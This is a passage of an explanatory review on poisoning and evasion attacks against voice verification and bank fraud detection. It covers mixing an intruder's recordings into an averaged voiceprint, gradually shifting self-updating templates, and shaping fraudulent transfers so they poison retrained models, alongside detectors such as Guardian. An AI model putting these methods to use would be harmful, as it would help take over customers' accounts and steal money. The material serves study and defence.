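# Data poisoning and input manipulation against voice recognition and fraud detection systems

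## How do voice recognition and fraud detection depend on stored data?

Voice recognition covers several tasks. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, speaker identification picks out which of a set of known speakers is talking, and speech-to-text turns speech into written words. In banking, fraud detection is the automatic screening of payments for signs of theft. A bank may use both on the same customer within minutes, first verifying her voice to let her into telephone banking and then using a model to score the transfer she makes.

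Voice recognition and fraud detection systems both need stored data to judge a new input. A voice verifier compares a new recording with an earlier one, and a fraud detector needs a customer's history to tell whether a transfer of 3,100 euros is unusual for that customer. Because the organisation collects this data beforehand, much of it from outsiders, an attacker has two broad options. Data poisoning means adding or altering stored or training data so that later decisions are wrong. Input manipulation means crafting an input to an already trained model so that the model makes an error.

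### A phone call

A bank may check a customer's voice when she rings. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides the work behind that check into training, enrolment and recognition.

Long before the customer signed up, a developer trained a neural network on a great many recordings, each labeled with the speaker's name. VoxCeleb2, a speech collection that researchers use for this, holds 1,092,009 files from 5,994 people. The customer does not need to be among them, because the network learns to turn any recording into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar voices lie close together. The list has 512 numbers in Deep Speaker, one of two models examined in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication* (Li, Baird and Lin, 2022).

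Deep Speaker's training rule works on three recordings at a time, two from speaker A and one from speaker B. Writing f for the embedding, the network tries to make this quantity small:

max( ‖f(A₁) − f(A₂)‖² − ‖f(A₁) − f(B)‖² + α, 0 )

The first term is the squared distance between A's two recordings, the second is the squared distance from A to B, and α is a safety margin that the designer picks. With a margin of 0.2, if A's recordings lie 0.3 apart and B lies 0.9 away, the result is zero and the network does not change. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.7, the result is 0.36 − 0.49 + 0.2 = 0.07, and training adjusts the network to move A's recordings closer together and B's farther away. Training does not check the labels, so if someone labels another person's recording as A's, the same calculation moves two different people's recordings closer together.

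The customer then enrols by recording a few utterances. Li and colleagues tested enrolment on two consumer assistants and found that Amazon Alexa required four short utterances and Apple's Siri three. In the type of system they then studied, the network turns each utterance into an embedding and the service stores the average as the customer's voiceprint. The network is not retrained at this step, because that would keep the user waiting a very long time. The voiceprint therefore rests on a few seconds of audio. One recording is a quarter of the evidence in an enrolment of four, compared with a millionth in a training set of a million.

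Then she calls. The network turns her speech into a fresh embedding x, and the system compares x with the voiceprint v, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(x, v) = (x · v) / (‖x‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system accepts the caller if the similarity reaches a threshold. For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the voiceprint is (0.6, 0.8). If the customer is slightly hoarse and her embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.96. A stranger whose embedding is (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.60, so a threshold of 0.75 accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. The rule measures only closeness, so any sound whose embedding is close enough to the voiceprint will pass, including sound from a loudspeaker. Designers therefore often add an anti-spoofing check, a separate model with its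 own training data that tries to distinguish live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech.

Speaker identification uses the same embeddings but compares the caller with every stored voiceprint and takes the best match. Kamel and colleagues single out the closed-set version as a weak design for security because it always matches the caller to an enrolled person, even when the caller is a stranger. Open-set identification can also return no match.

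Passive systems collect speech during ordinary conversation, while active systems ask for a set phrase. Kamel and colleagues describe deployments that use passive checks for routine business and a spoken challenge before a high-value transaction. Some recent designs connect an audio encoder to a large language model that outputs a verdict on the speaker in plain words, so they no longer rely on embedding similarity alone. Early versions of these designs performed worse than specialised verifiers, but newer ones match or beat those verifiers on some short utterances.

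Speech-to-text is separate from speaker verification, even when both run on the same call. If a bank's phone menu understands "I'd like to send some money", the words were transcribed by a different model from the one that verifies the caller. The speech-to-text model learned from transcribed speech and needs no voiceprint, so it works for people who never enrolled. An attack that makes it transcribe the wrong words is little evidence that a verifier would accept the wrong person, and results from either task should be applied to the other with caution. Kamel and colleagues excluded papers on speech-to-text alone from their survey.

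### A bank transfer

Once the customer has access to her account, she sends money. Banks rarely publish how they screen transfers, but *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, 2023) reconstructs the process in some detail using records from an Italian bank.

One of their records shows a transfer of 3,100 euros to an Italian account number (IBAN) at 18:03:31 on 24 October 2014, confirmed by SMS. It also includes the internet address of the customer's device, the network and country associated with that address, and identifiers for the banking session and the customer. The system can tell little from these raw fields until it compares them with the customer's history.

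Fraud detection depends on stored data through aggregated features, which are model inputs that the bank computes from stored history. For some of these, the bank groups the customer's earlier transfers by a field such as the beneficiary's IBAN or the device's address, then calculates the count, sum, mean or standard deviation within a window of 1 hour or 1, 7, 14 or 30 days. Other features record the hours since the customer last used the same internet address, or whether the customer has paid this IBAN before. Together with the direct features, these made 174 candidates, which the researchers then narrowed down for each model.

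A fraud detection model can receive quite different inputs for two transfers of the same amount, because some inputs are calculated from the customer's stored payment history. Suppose a customer sends 3,100 euros to a beneficiary she has paid 900, 1,000 and 1,100 euros over the past month. The thirty-day count is 3, the sum is 3,000 euros and the mean is 1,000 euros, so the new transfer is 2,100 euros above the mean. If she sent the same amount to an account she had never paid, the count and sum would be 0 and the "new beneficiary" flag would be on.

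*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) reports the usual reason for profiling honest customers rather than fraudsters: fraudsters change their behaviour quickly, so customers' regular habits are easier to identify than a pattern common to frauds. Paladini and colleagues exclude known frauds from the history they use to compute these habits, but an undetected fraud stays in and is then treated as part of the customer's normal behaviour.

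The model combines the features into a score, and a score above some cut-off raises an alert. The payment waits while the model runs, so a slow model annoys every customer, as Wickramanayake and colleagues point out. The alert goes to a human reviewer. Paladini and colleagues assume that reviewers normally look only at transfers the system has flagged, which seems true of any bank with too many transfers for its staff to check. A fraudulent transfer that the model misses therefore enters the records as legitimate without human review. The bank may correct the record later if the victim complains.

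Finally, the bank retrains its model, because people's spending drifts and a model from last year gradually becomes less accurate. The Milan group retrained weekly in some experiments and every two weeks in others, and gave each past transfer a weight of e^(−t/k), where t is its age in hours and k is 4,380 hours, or half a year. A two-week-old transfer then has about 0.93 times the weight of a new one, and a year-old transfer about 0.14 times. This weighting is a reasonable response to drift, but it gives the most influence to the newest records, which customers have had the least time to dispute.

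The legitimate transfers in this study were real and dated from 2012 to 2015. Most of the frauds were synthetic, though banking experts had validated the procedure that generated them. The results are therefore best read as those of a careful model of one bank.

### How the errors are counted

Voice recognition researchers and fraud detection researchers count errors differently. In the payment examples below, the system screens 730 payments, 10 of which are fraudulent.

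| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Share of impostors whom the verifier lets in | 2 of 100 impostors: 2% |
| False rejection rate | Share of genuine speakers whom it turns away | 4 of 100 customers: 4% |
| Equal error rate | The common value at the threshold where those two rates match | Both at 3%: 3% |
| Recall | Share of frauds that the system flags | 9 of 10 frauds: 90% |
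| Precision | Share of alerts that turn out to be fraud | 9 of 45 alerts: 20% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate payments that it flags | 36 of 720 payments: 5% |

A stricter threshold for voices lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection, and the equal error rate summarizes this trade-off in one figure. For payments, the problem is low precision. One of the Milan models, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost, had a recall of 93.6% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, but its precision was 19.7%, meaning that about four in five alerts concerned legitimate transfers.

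False alarms are common mostly because fraud is rare. In the natural data sets that Wickramanayake and colleagues reviewed, the share of fraud ranged from 0.004% to 1.84%, so even a small error rate on legitimate payments is enough for false alarms to outnumber real frauds. A model that labelled every transfer in the Milan data legitimate would be about 99% accurate but would catch no fraud. The researchers who worked with that data therefore chose their models by a score that gives the frauds as a group the same weight as all the legitimate transfers together, and accepted the resulting false alarms. All six of their systems caught more than 90% of frauds, but at most 22% of the transfers each system flagged were fraudulent.

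A missed fraud can empty an account, but each false alarm requires an investigation and tries the customer's patience. Four in five alerts are already false, so a bank can't easily flag everything that looks slightly odd.

These figures normally describe ordinary traffic. The impostors in a standard verification test are other people in the data set, using their normal voices. A low equal error rate is therefore good evidence that the system will not accept a stranger by accident, but much weaker evidence that it will stop someone who has prepared an attack.

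### Three places to attack

In both voice recognition and fraud detection, an attacker can change the input, a stored record that the system reads when making a decision, or the data used to train the model. For voice recognition, these are the call audio, the voiceprint and the training recordings with their speaker labels. For fraud detection, they are the payment, the customer's history and the labelled past cases. How outsiders reach each of these varies considerably between systems.

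The standard vocabulary comes from a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST AI 100-2, last updated in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks first by stage. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples. Evasion, or input manipulation, happens during deployment, when the attacker alters the input to a trained model. The best-known form of evasion is the adversarial example, an input altered by an optimisation procedure so that a model misjudges it.

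Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by aim. An integrity violation makes the model produce the answer the attacker wants, such as accepting the wrong caller. An availability breakdown makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for instance by locking customers out. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its data. Most of the attacks that concern banks here are integrity violations.

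Attacks also differ in what the attacker must control, which explains why some are harder to arrange than others. Evasion requires control of the input only. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen signal (the trigger) is present, so it requires control of both some training data and the later input.

Attacks on stored records fit this scheme badly. Swapping a voiceprint or padding out a payment history changes no training example, and the attacker may leave the final input alone. The nearest term in the NIST document is "resource control", which Vassilev and colleagues define for generative AI as modifying a document or web page that the model will read at run time. A customer's transaction history plays a similar role for a fraud model, since altering it can change the model's output without retraining. In their survey, Kamel and colleagues describe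 a voice system in three phases but sort attacks into only two, training and inference, so enrolment has no category of its own. Li and colleagues place data poisoning at the registration of a new user in their introduction, but in their threat model they reserve the term for training and treat tampering with enrolment as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts the traffic between user and service. The wider usage, which covers enrolment as well as training, suits these systems better, because in both cases the harm comes from bad data that the organisation has stored and continues to trust.

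In fraud detection, the three places are also linked. A fraudulent transfer first reaches the system as an input. If the system accepts it, the transfer joins the customer's history and shifts her averages, and at the next retraining it enters the training set as an example of a legitimate transfer. Paladini and colleagues therefore treat such transfers as both evasion and poisoning. The voice pipeline described above has no such loop. Accepting a call does not change the voiceprint or the network, so an attacker needs a separate way to tamper with each.

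The attacker has limited control over the loop. In the Milan threat model, he chooses how many transfers to send, when, and for how much, but the bank calculates the model's inputs from those transfers, so he cannot directly enter a thirty-day mean of 1,000 euros. He does not set the labels either. Vassilev and colleagues call that restriction "label limit" and associate it with clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example keeps its correct label. Fraud data is an unusual case because the bank itself mislabels any theft it fails to notice, so the training example has the wrong label even though the attacker did not set it.

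### What the attacker knows

Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker knew beforehand. Researchers classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, for full, partial or no inside knowledge, but they set the boundaries between these categories differently.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Full knowledge, including training data, architecture and settings | Anything in between, such as the architecture without the parameters | Little or nothing, though the attacker may submit queries and see the results |
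| Kamel and colleagues | Architecture, parameters, gradients and training data | Sees the system's scores, not its internals | Sees only "accept" or "reject" |
| Paladini and colleagues | Everything, including the victims' past transfers and the retraining schedule | The features, the retraining schedule and some of the victims' past transfers | Some of the victims' past transfers |

Kamel and colleagues would call an attack grey-box if the attacker can read a verifier's similarity score but knows nothing else. In the NIST taxonomy, the same attack is black-box. The black-box attacker in the Milan study knows how his victims spend because he has been watching their accounts, probably through malware. Two success rates labelled "black-box" can therefore describe very different attacks, so it is safer to check what each attacker could see.

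White-box results show the worst case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Paladini and colleagues consider such knowledge hardly achievable against a real bank, and Vassilev and colleagues value white-box tests mainly for measuring how a system or proposed defence performs against the strongest attacker. Partial knowledge matters more in finance. Vassilev and colleagues note that knowledge of the feature representation is an important assumption wherever a system computes features before passing data to the model, and they give finance as an example. A thief who knows that the bank computes a thirty-day mean per beneficiary can work out what feature values a planned transfer will produce.

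Attackers without inside access can build a surrogate model that imitates the target and test inputs on it first. This works to the extent that different models make similar mistakes, a property researchers call transferability. Training the surrogate also requires data. The Milan study assumes that the thief has a set of real bank transfers, an assumption that Paladini and colleagues admit is hard to meet because banks do not share their records. In their experiments, the researchers trained the surrogate on the same Italian bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013, which is a generous assumption for an attacker with no inside knowledge.

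## Why can outsiders influence what these systems store and learn?

An attacker can feed data to voice recognition and fraud detection systems through the same channels as everyone else, but each channel can change only some of what the systems store. For example, a volunteer who uploads a training recording can change quite different stored information from a thief with a stolen bank login.

The table describes typical designs, but individual services vary. Linked-account records are data the bank stores about other parties to a payment, such as the number of recent frauds at a shop's card terminal.

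| Data store | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | How long a bad entry lasts | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training audio | Volunteers, people who post audio online, data suppliers, the developer's staff | During training | Until the developer removes the recording and trains a new model without it | Probably nobody, unless an automatic filter catches it |
| Voiceprint | The person who enrols and the service's own software; in self-updating systems, anyone the system accepts | At every check | Until the customer enrols again | The customer, if the system starts rejecting her |
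| Transaction history | The customer and anyone who controls her account | At every payment, through aggregated features, and again at retraining | Up to 30 days in the Milan averages, longer in flags such as "has paid this IBAN before" | The customer, if she reads her statement |
| Fraud labels | The bank's software and reviewers; customers indirectly, by complaining | At retraining | Until the bank corrects it, though its weight may fade over months | The victim, or a reviewer if the payment raised an alert |
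| Linked-account records | Anyone whose payments involve the same terminal or account, and the bank that labels those payments | At every payment that involves them | Days, for a count of recent frauds | Bank staff, since customers cannot see these records |

### Why the data is exposed

When a customer enrols, a voice recognition service has to accept her recording without an earlier voiceprint to compare it with, so it must establish her identity some other way. If an impostor passes that check, the service stores the wrong voice under the customer's name. *Version Control of Speaker Recognition Systems* (Wang and Lopez Moreno, 2020) calls speaker recognition "stateful" because the verdict on a new recording depends on earlier ones. A bad enrolment recording therefore affects every later check, whereas speech-to-text is typically stateless, so a misheard word in one call usually has no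 effect on the next.

A bad recording can also outlast the model that first processed it. A voiceprint from one network doesn't work with another, so the service has to recompute every voiceprint when the developer updates the network, typically every few weeks or months. Wang and Lopez Moreno, of Google, describe services that keep the enrolment audio for this purpose. If one of a customer's recordings is really someone else's, it will go into the new voiceprint too. Li and colleagues exploited enrolment this way, mixing an attacker's recordings with the victim's.

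Training audio comes from strangers because models need more of it than a developer could easily record. Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-Audio-XL*, collected 1.48 billion clips, 1.18 billion of them from YouTube, and reduced them to 365 million clips lasting 1.39 million hours. One person would need about 159 years to play them all without a break, so software did most of the checking. It removed silent files, duplicates and clips that also appear in test sets, and thinned out common kinds of sound. These steps are meant to improve data quality, and a subtly altered clip of ordinary speech could probably pass them. For audio found on web pages, the researchers also gave their captioning software the surrounding text, so whoever wrote the page had some influence over the description as well as the sound.

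Only 44.8% of those clips are speech, and the collection is meant for matching sounds with descriptions, so it shows the scale of scraping but not how any bank's supplier trains a verifier. Speech-to-text developers use similar sources. *Loquacious Set* (2025) combines volunteers' recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice project with YouTube speech and three other collections, for a total of 25,000 hours that companies may use commercially. A bad recording in any of the five could reach products whose makers never dealt with the person who supplied it. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) assume that the attacker is such a contributor, who controls a small number of crowdsourced samples and knows nothing about the model.

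Listening to training clips may not reveal that they have been poisoned. In *VENOMAVE*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) altered clips so that a speech-to-text model would later transcribe one chosen utterance incorrectly, then asked people to transcribe the clips. On average, the listeners wrote down the original words for more than 85% of them, so a reviewer checking such clips against their transcripts would usually find that they matched. The listeners were asked to transcribe, though, and a reviewer listening for odd noises might do better.

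Some developers also leave the labelling to a model. For *GigaSpeech 3* (2026), a collection of Arabic speech from the web, professionals transcribed a small subset and models labelled the rest. *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps a machine transcript only if the model's confidence exceeds 75%. This removes low-confidence transcripts but keeps any errors that score above the threshold, which the next model learns as correct.

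Systems that update themselves can make the same kind of error with customers' data. Voices change with age, and *Speaker Verification Across Ages* (2023) examines how the time between enrolment and a later recording affects verification. Re-enrolling everyone takes time and staff (*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems*, 2012), so designers have looked for ways to update the stored reference during normal use.

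Apple's Face ID updates its stored reference during use, according to *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019). After a successful unlock, it can add the new face sample if the image is good enough. It can also add a rejected sample if the user promptly enters the correct passcode. Someone who cannot open the protected storage can therefore still change its contents by getting a sample accepted. Microsoft's Windows Hello makes this harder by requiring a PIN or password before it updates. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) reports no known use of self-updating in deployed face verification and gives security as one reason, but Face ID is an example of such use.

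That evidence concerns faces, whereas the voice services that Wang and Lopez Moreno describe recompute voiceprints from the old audio without adding later calls. Self-updating is therefore a risk only for voice systems that learn from the calls they accept. Fraud detectors do learn from the payments they accept, because they are retrained to keep up with customers' spending, and the retraining treats an unnoticed theft as an ordinary payment.

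Attackers have a strong reason to try, since a single accepted transfer pays immediately. Paladini and colleagues report that financial institutions expect to recover less than 25% of their fraud losses. In their simulations, thieves with partial or no inside knowledge stole between 41,995 and 388,342 euros on average, depending on the setting, even though the detectors caught 55% to 91% of the attacks. Gains of that size would explain why a thief might persist with a method that usually ends in detection. Fooling a voice check pays less directly, because the caller's transfer still has to pass fraud screening. Uploading an altered recording to a public collection is an even less direct way to profit.

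### What limits the attacker

Kamel and colleagues consider a bare "accept" or "reject" the closest match to what production voice systems return. Without a similarity score, an attacker can't tell whether a change to his recording brought it closer to the voiceprint. This especially hampers attacks on self-updating voiceprints, because changing one gradually takes a series of accepted samples.

A thief testing which payments a bank's fraud model accepts can't tell right away whether a test worked. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that investigators may examine a payment after it has gone through and then block the card. This uncertainty applies to transaction histories, fraud labels and linked-account records. It matters less for training audio, because the hypothetical contributor in Xin and colleagues' work uploads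 samples without querying the model.

Attackers who want to poison training audio mainly struggle to get access to it. Developers typically train commercial voice models offline and apart from customers' data, and Kamel and colleagues criticise several poisoning experiments for ignoring this. They argue that attacks on training generally require an insider or a compromised source further up the supply chain. Public collections are one such source, so attackers have easier access when developers rely on them. Even then, a contributor can't choose which company will use his recording, or be sure that any will. Wijngaard and colleagues excluded about three in four of the clips they collected from their final training set, for reasons such as duplication, length and an oversupply of similar sounds.

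Voiceprints are hard to alter directly. If a phone keeps the reference in protected hardware, as Apple's do, an attacker has to work through the microphone or camera. Each sample must be similar enough to the stored reference for the system to add it, and Face ID demands a PIN after five failed attempts. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the attacker must also keep the system working for its owner, because a customer who is often rejected may enrol again and erase the attacker's changes. If the system never updates the reference from use, the attacker cannot change it gradually and has to interfere with enrolment or reach the stored data.

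Where a service stores its voiceprints also affects how many people one break-in can harm. Wang and Lopez Moreno describe services that use a central database and others that keep each voiceprint on the customer's device. In a hybrid design, the device stores the voiceprint, usually encrypted, and sends it to the server with each request. Someone who breaks into a central database might reach every customer, rather than only the owners of one phone.

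A thief can add payments to a transaction history but cannot directly set the features aggregated from it. Suppose a customer has made 20 payments averaging 50 euros in the past 30 days, for a total of 1,000 euros, and a thief wants to raise the mean to 500 euros. A single payment would have to be 9,500 euros, since (1,000 + 9,500) / 21 = 500, and would look far more suspicious than the theft it was meant to prepare. Ten payments of 1,400 euros each would also work, but they would raise the count from 20 to 30 and the sum from 1,000 to 15,000 euros. Because changing one feature changes others, Lunghi and colleagues consider payments that produce an exact chosen set of feature values extremely hard or even impossible to find. The Milan attackers avoided the problem by starting with plausible transfers and calculating the features afterwards.

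Fraud labels are harder for outsiders to influence, because a thief can affect them only through the bank's own mistakes. Someone who posts audio online may have more control, because he can choose both the recording and the text that goes with it. Human transcribers and validators reduce that control where a project can afford them.

Linked-account records are hard to exploit because outsiders seldom know what they contain. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of a feature that averages the number of frauds at a card terminal over the last few days. Customers and fraudsters normally don't know its value, so a fraudster can't take it into account when planning a payment.

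All attacks through payments also use up cards or accounts. A stolen or cloned card costs money, and automatic checks limit how often a thief can use it. In the Milan model, a single flagged transfer puts the victim's account on hold. Lunghi and colleagues consider an attacker with unlimited cards. He could study the detector using each card only once, so later blocks would not matter, and he could finish before retraining changed the model. Real attackers have a budget, and it is still unknown how many cards they would need to pose a realistic threat. Uploading audio to a public collection requires no stolen account, so this limit does not protect training audio.

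Researchers disagree about how well these obstacles protect a fraud model from poisoning. Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning is very difficult because outsiders generally can't reach the training set, and banks process so many payments that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to add enough of their own. But Paladini and colleagues report successful simulated attacks on thirty customers. The argument from volume is convincing if the attacker wants to weaken the detector for everyone, but weaker if he wants to change decisions about a few accounts, because his payments then join a short personal history as well as the bank's vast training set. Lunghi and colleagues also acknowledge that he may need fewer payments because recent ones have extra influence when the model is retrained.

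## How can one voiceprint come to accept two people?

A service often builds a voiceprint from only three or four short recordings, so an attacker who replaces some of them can change it a lot, perhaps enough that the service accepts his voice as well as the customer's. He can try this once, during enrolment, or gradually, if the service updates the voiceprint from later logins.

### Mixing two voices in one average

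*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) gives the formula for the average that many services store as a voiceprint:

v = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Here f turns a recording x into an embedding, and n is the number of enrolment recordings. Every recording has the same weight, regardless of who is speaking.

Suppose the owner's recordings all produce the embedding (1, 0) and an intruder's all produce (0, 1). These embeddings are at right angles, so a service using a voiceprint made from either person alone would reject the other. If half the recordings are the intruder's, the averaged voiceprint is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each speaker's embedding. A service with a threshold of 0.6 would accept both people. If only a quarter are the intruder's, the average is (0.75, 0.25), and the service would still accept only the owner.

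| Intruder's recordings | Cosine with owner | Cosine with intruder | Accepted at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.95 | 0.32 | Owner |
| 1 of 3 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Owner |
| 2 of 4, or 5 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Both |
| 2 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.89 | Intruder |

In this example, the intruder and the owner must each account for at least 43% of the recordings to be accepted. With only three recordings, one of them accounts for at most a third, so the voiceprint can't accept both.

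Real voices can score higher or lower than this. Two strangers may sound somewhat alike, and if their embeddings have a cosine of 0.3, an intruder who supplies one in three of the enrolled recordings scores 0.64, which is enough to be accepted. But nobody sounds exactly the same twice. If a fresh recording has a cosine of 0.8 with the speaker's own average, an even mix of two voices at right angles could give each speaker only about 0.57, and the service would reject both. A shared voiceprint is therefore geometrically possible, but only tests on real voices can show how often it happens.

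Averaging the enrolment embeddings also gives some protection. If a service instead kept each embedding separately and accepted any caller close enough to one of them, an intruder would need only one recording of their own among those stored, however many the owner had supplied.

### How often the attack worked

Li and colleagues tested the attack on Deep Speaker and a network from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG). They used the VoxCeleb collections and LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Most experiments used ten recordings per person.

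In the first of the attack's two stages, before training, the researchers labelled the attacker's recordings with the identities of 5% or 10% of the training speakers. They expected the network to give the attacker an embedding similar to many other people's, and they compare this embedding to a master key. Poisoning 5% of the accounts lowered Deep Speaker's overall accuracy on LibriSpeech only from 98.5% to 98.2%, so a developer who checked only the accuracy would probably notice nothing.

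For the enrolment stage, Li and colleagues chose new victims who were not in the training data and replaced half of each victim's recordings with the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker could then log in to the victim's account with his own voice. They also ran this stage on networks trained on clean data, so readers can see how much each stage contributed.

| Network and test recordings | Clean training data | 5% of training accounts poisoned | 10% of training accounts poisoned |
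|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 93.7% | 95.3% | Not tested |
| VGG, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG, VoxCeleb | 99.7% | 99.5% | Not tested |

Replacing enrolment recordings accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. Poisoning the training data as well raised the success rate by at most about five percentage points for Deep Speaker, and lowered it slightly or considerably for VGG. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from a network trained on clean data.

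These figures count the attacker's logins. The researchers define a successful attack as one that leaves both people with access, but they do not report separately how often the owner could still log in. The even mix makes it likely that the owner still could.

Kamel and colleagues object that the experiment is unrealistic because Li and colleagues used ten enrolment recordings, whereas real systems usually take one to three, and gave the attacker access to the training data. The second objection is convincing but applies only to the mislabelling stage, which contributed little. An attacker who replaces enrolment recordings doesn't need to touch the training data or know the network's parameters.

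The number of recordings is a more serious problem for an attacker at the enrolment stage, although fewer recordings don't always make the attack harder, because the share he replaces matters more than the total. If a service takes two recordings, he can replace one to get an even mix, but if it takes three, he has to replace either a third or two thirds of them. If it takes only one, he can replace the owner's voice but cannot mix his own with it. Li and colleagues did not test such short enrolments, so their 88% should not be read as a success rate for a service that asks for three phrases.

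The attacker must also intercept the customer's connection during enrolment. Li and colleagues suggest that known flaws in home routers could make this possible. Averaging at enrolment is still a real weakness, because their experiment shows what could follow a successful interception. But the experiment replaced files in a data set, so it gives no estimate of how often an interception would succeed in practice.

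### Finding the second voice

A service might try to catch the attack by looking for unusual recordings. Li and colleagues first plotted the audio and the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that draws data with many dimensions as a flat map. Recordings from attacked and normal accounts were thoroughly mixed. Standard classifiers did little better. With 5% of accounts attacked, a nearest-neighbour method found 58.3% of the attacked accounts but also flagged 48.3% of the normal ones, which is not much better than chance.

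The researchers suspect that the network's training is responsible, because it pulls together any recordings that share a label. This may explain part of the difficulty, but the enrolment attack also works on networks with clean training data. A simpler explanation is that the intruder's recording is ordinary human speech, which seems odd only when someone compares it with the other recordings in the same account.

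Li and colleagues' own detector, Guardian, makes that comparison. It takes two embeddings from one account and arranges their numbers in alternating rows of a 32-by-32 grid. A convolutional network, a neural network that detects local patterns, then estimates whether the account contains two people. Guardian repeats this for ten random pairs and classifies the account by comparing the ten results with those of known accounts.

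Guardian found 95.2% of the attacked accounts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of the normal ones. Its accuracy was 94.4%, against 52% to 64% for the earlier methods. As in fraud detection, recall is more informative than accuracy when attacks are rare, and Guardian's recall depended heavily on the design:

- When the researchers gave the network single embeddings instead of pairs, recall fell to 35.0%.
- With one random pair per account instead of ten, it was 45.8%. In an account with five recordings from each person, only 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain both voices, so one pair can easily miss the intruder.
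- Without extra examples of attacked accounts in the detector's training data, it was 26.6%.

Detecting a mixed account may not need a neural network. Li and colleagues also describe a plain check that averages the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs in an account, with a threshold that 95% of normal accounts pass. The average should drop sharply in a mixed account. For example, if same-person pairs average 0.8 and different-person pairs average 0, it drops from 0.8 to 0.36.

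Guardian caught only 27% of the attackers who could pass this check, but its results suggest that the check itself works well. Guardian missed only 4.8% of attacks overall, so if those attackers came from the same mix as the main test, no more than about 7% of all attacks can have passed the check. The check alone would then catch at least about 93% of attacks at a similar false alarm rate. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the check's score, but a service could try the check before building anything more elaborate.

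Guardian also does worse on noisy recordings, with 83.1% recall and a 13.5% false positive rate on VoxCeleb. If the attacker submits synthetic copies of the victim's voice, there is no second voice to find, and recall falls to 13.6%. DeepSonar, a detector of synthetic speech, caught 93.9% of accounts with cloned recordings but only 5% of those in which the attacker used his own voice. A service would need both kinds of check to guard against both attacks.

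False alarms would be the main drawback. If one enrolment in a thousand were an attack, Guardian's published rates would produce about 60 false alarms for every attack it caught. This may be tolerable, because a bank could ask the customer to enrol again through a safer channel, which is less disruptive than blocking a payment. Li and colleagues propose suspending the registration while human experts investigate, which would cost much more at that volume.

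In a later test, Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Voice Authentication Applications Against Targeted Data Poisoning*, attacked 5% of the LibriSpeech accounts and trained detectors on data with the same share of attacks. The best version of their detector found 92% of the attacked examples, compared with 55% for Guardian's design. Part of the gap may come from the training data, since Guardian's original results relied on more attacked accounts.

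The 92% refers to pairs of recordings. When Mohammadi and colleagues combined the pairs into a verdict on each account, which is what a service needs, recall was only about 70%. The detector found 99% of the attacked accounts when about two people carried out all the attacks, but 68% when 5% or 10% of users were attackers. The researchers think a greater variety of attackers' voices makes the task harder. With only two attackers, the detector may have learned to recognise their voices, which wouldn't help against a new attacker.

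The 5% in this test is the share of accounts poisoned. Li and colleagues had also tested that share, and the attacker still replaced five of the ten recordings in each poisoned account. The two tests are therefore more alike than they seem, although Kamel and colleagues consider this one more practical because it poisons so little data. Neither study shows whether a detector can find a single foreign recording among three.

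*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, adds a filter for hidden audio triggers. The paper reports catching 93% to 95% of replaced recordings, but 24% of the "attacked" verdicts on LibriSpeech and 32% of those on VoxCeleb were wrong.

### Voiceprints that change with use

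An attacker who misses the enrolment may get another chance if the service adds the embedding from each accepted login to the stored average. The service would reject his own voice at first, so he starts with a sample that lies between the two voices but is close enough to the owner's to pass. Once the service adds it, the average moves slightly towards his voice, and his next sample can be a little more like his own.

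In the earlier example, with a threshold of 0.6 and two voices at right angles, a voiceprint made from three recordings would accept the intruder's natural voice after four well-chosen samples, and one made from ten recordings would accept it after eleven. In both cases the owner's cosine stays above 0.75, so she could still log in. This assumes that every sample lands exactly at the limit of what the service accepts and that the owner never logs in meanwhile, since each of her logins would pull the average back.

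The experimental evidence comes mainly from face recognition. Lovisotto and colleagues used photographs of 1,000 attacker–victim pairs to simulate attackers wearing specially coloured glasses, and tested them on three face recognition networks. The attacker knew how the network worked and had one photograph of the victim, but did not know the stored reference. The table shows how often the system came to accept most photographs of the attacker without the glasses.

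| How the system compares faces | After 1 added sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average, all samples weighted equally | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
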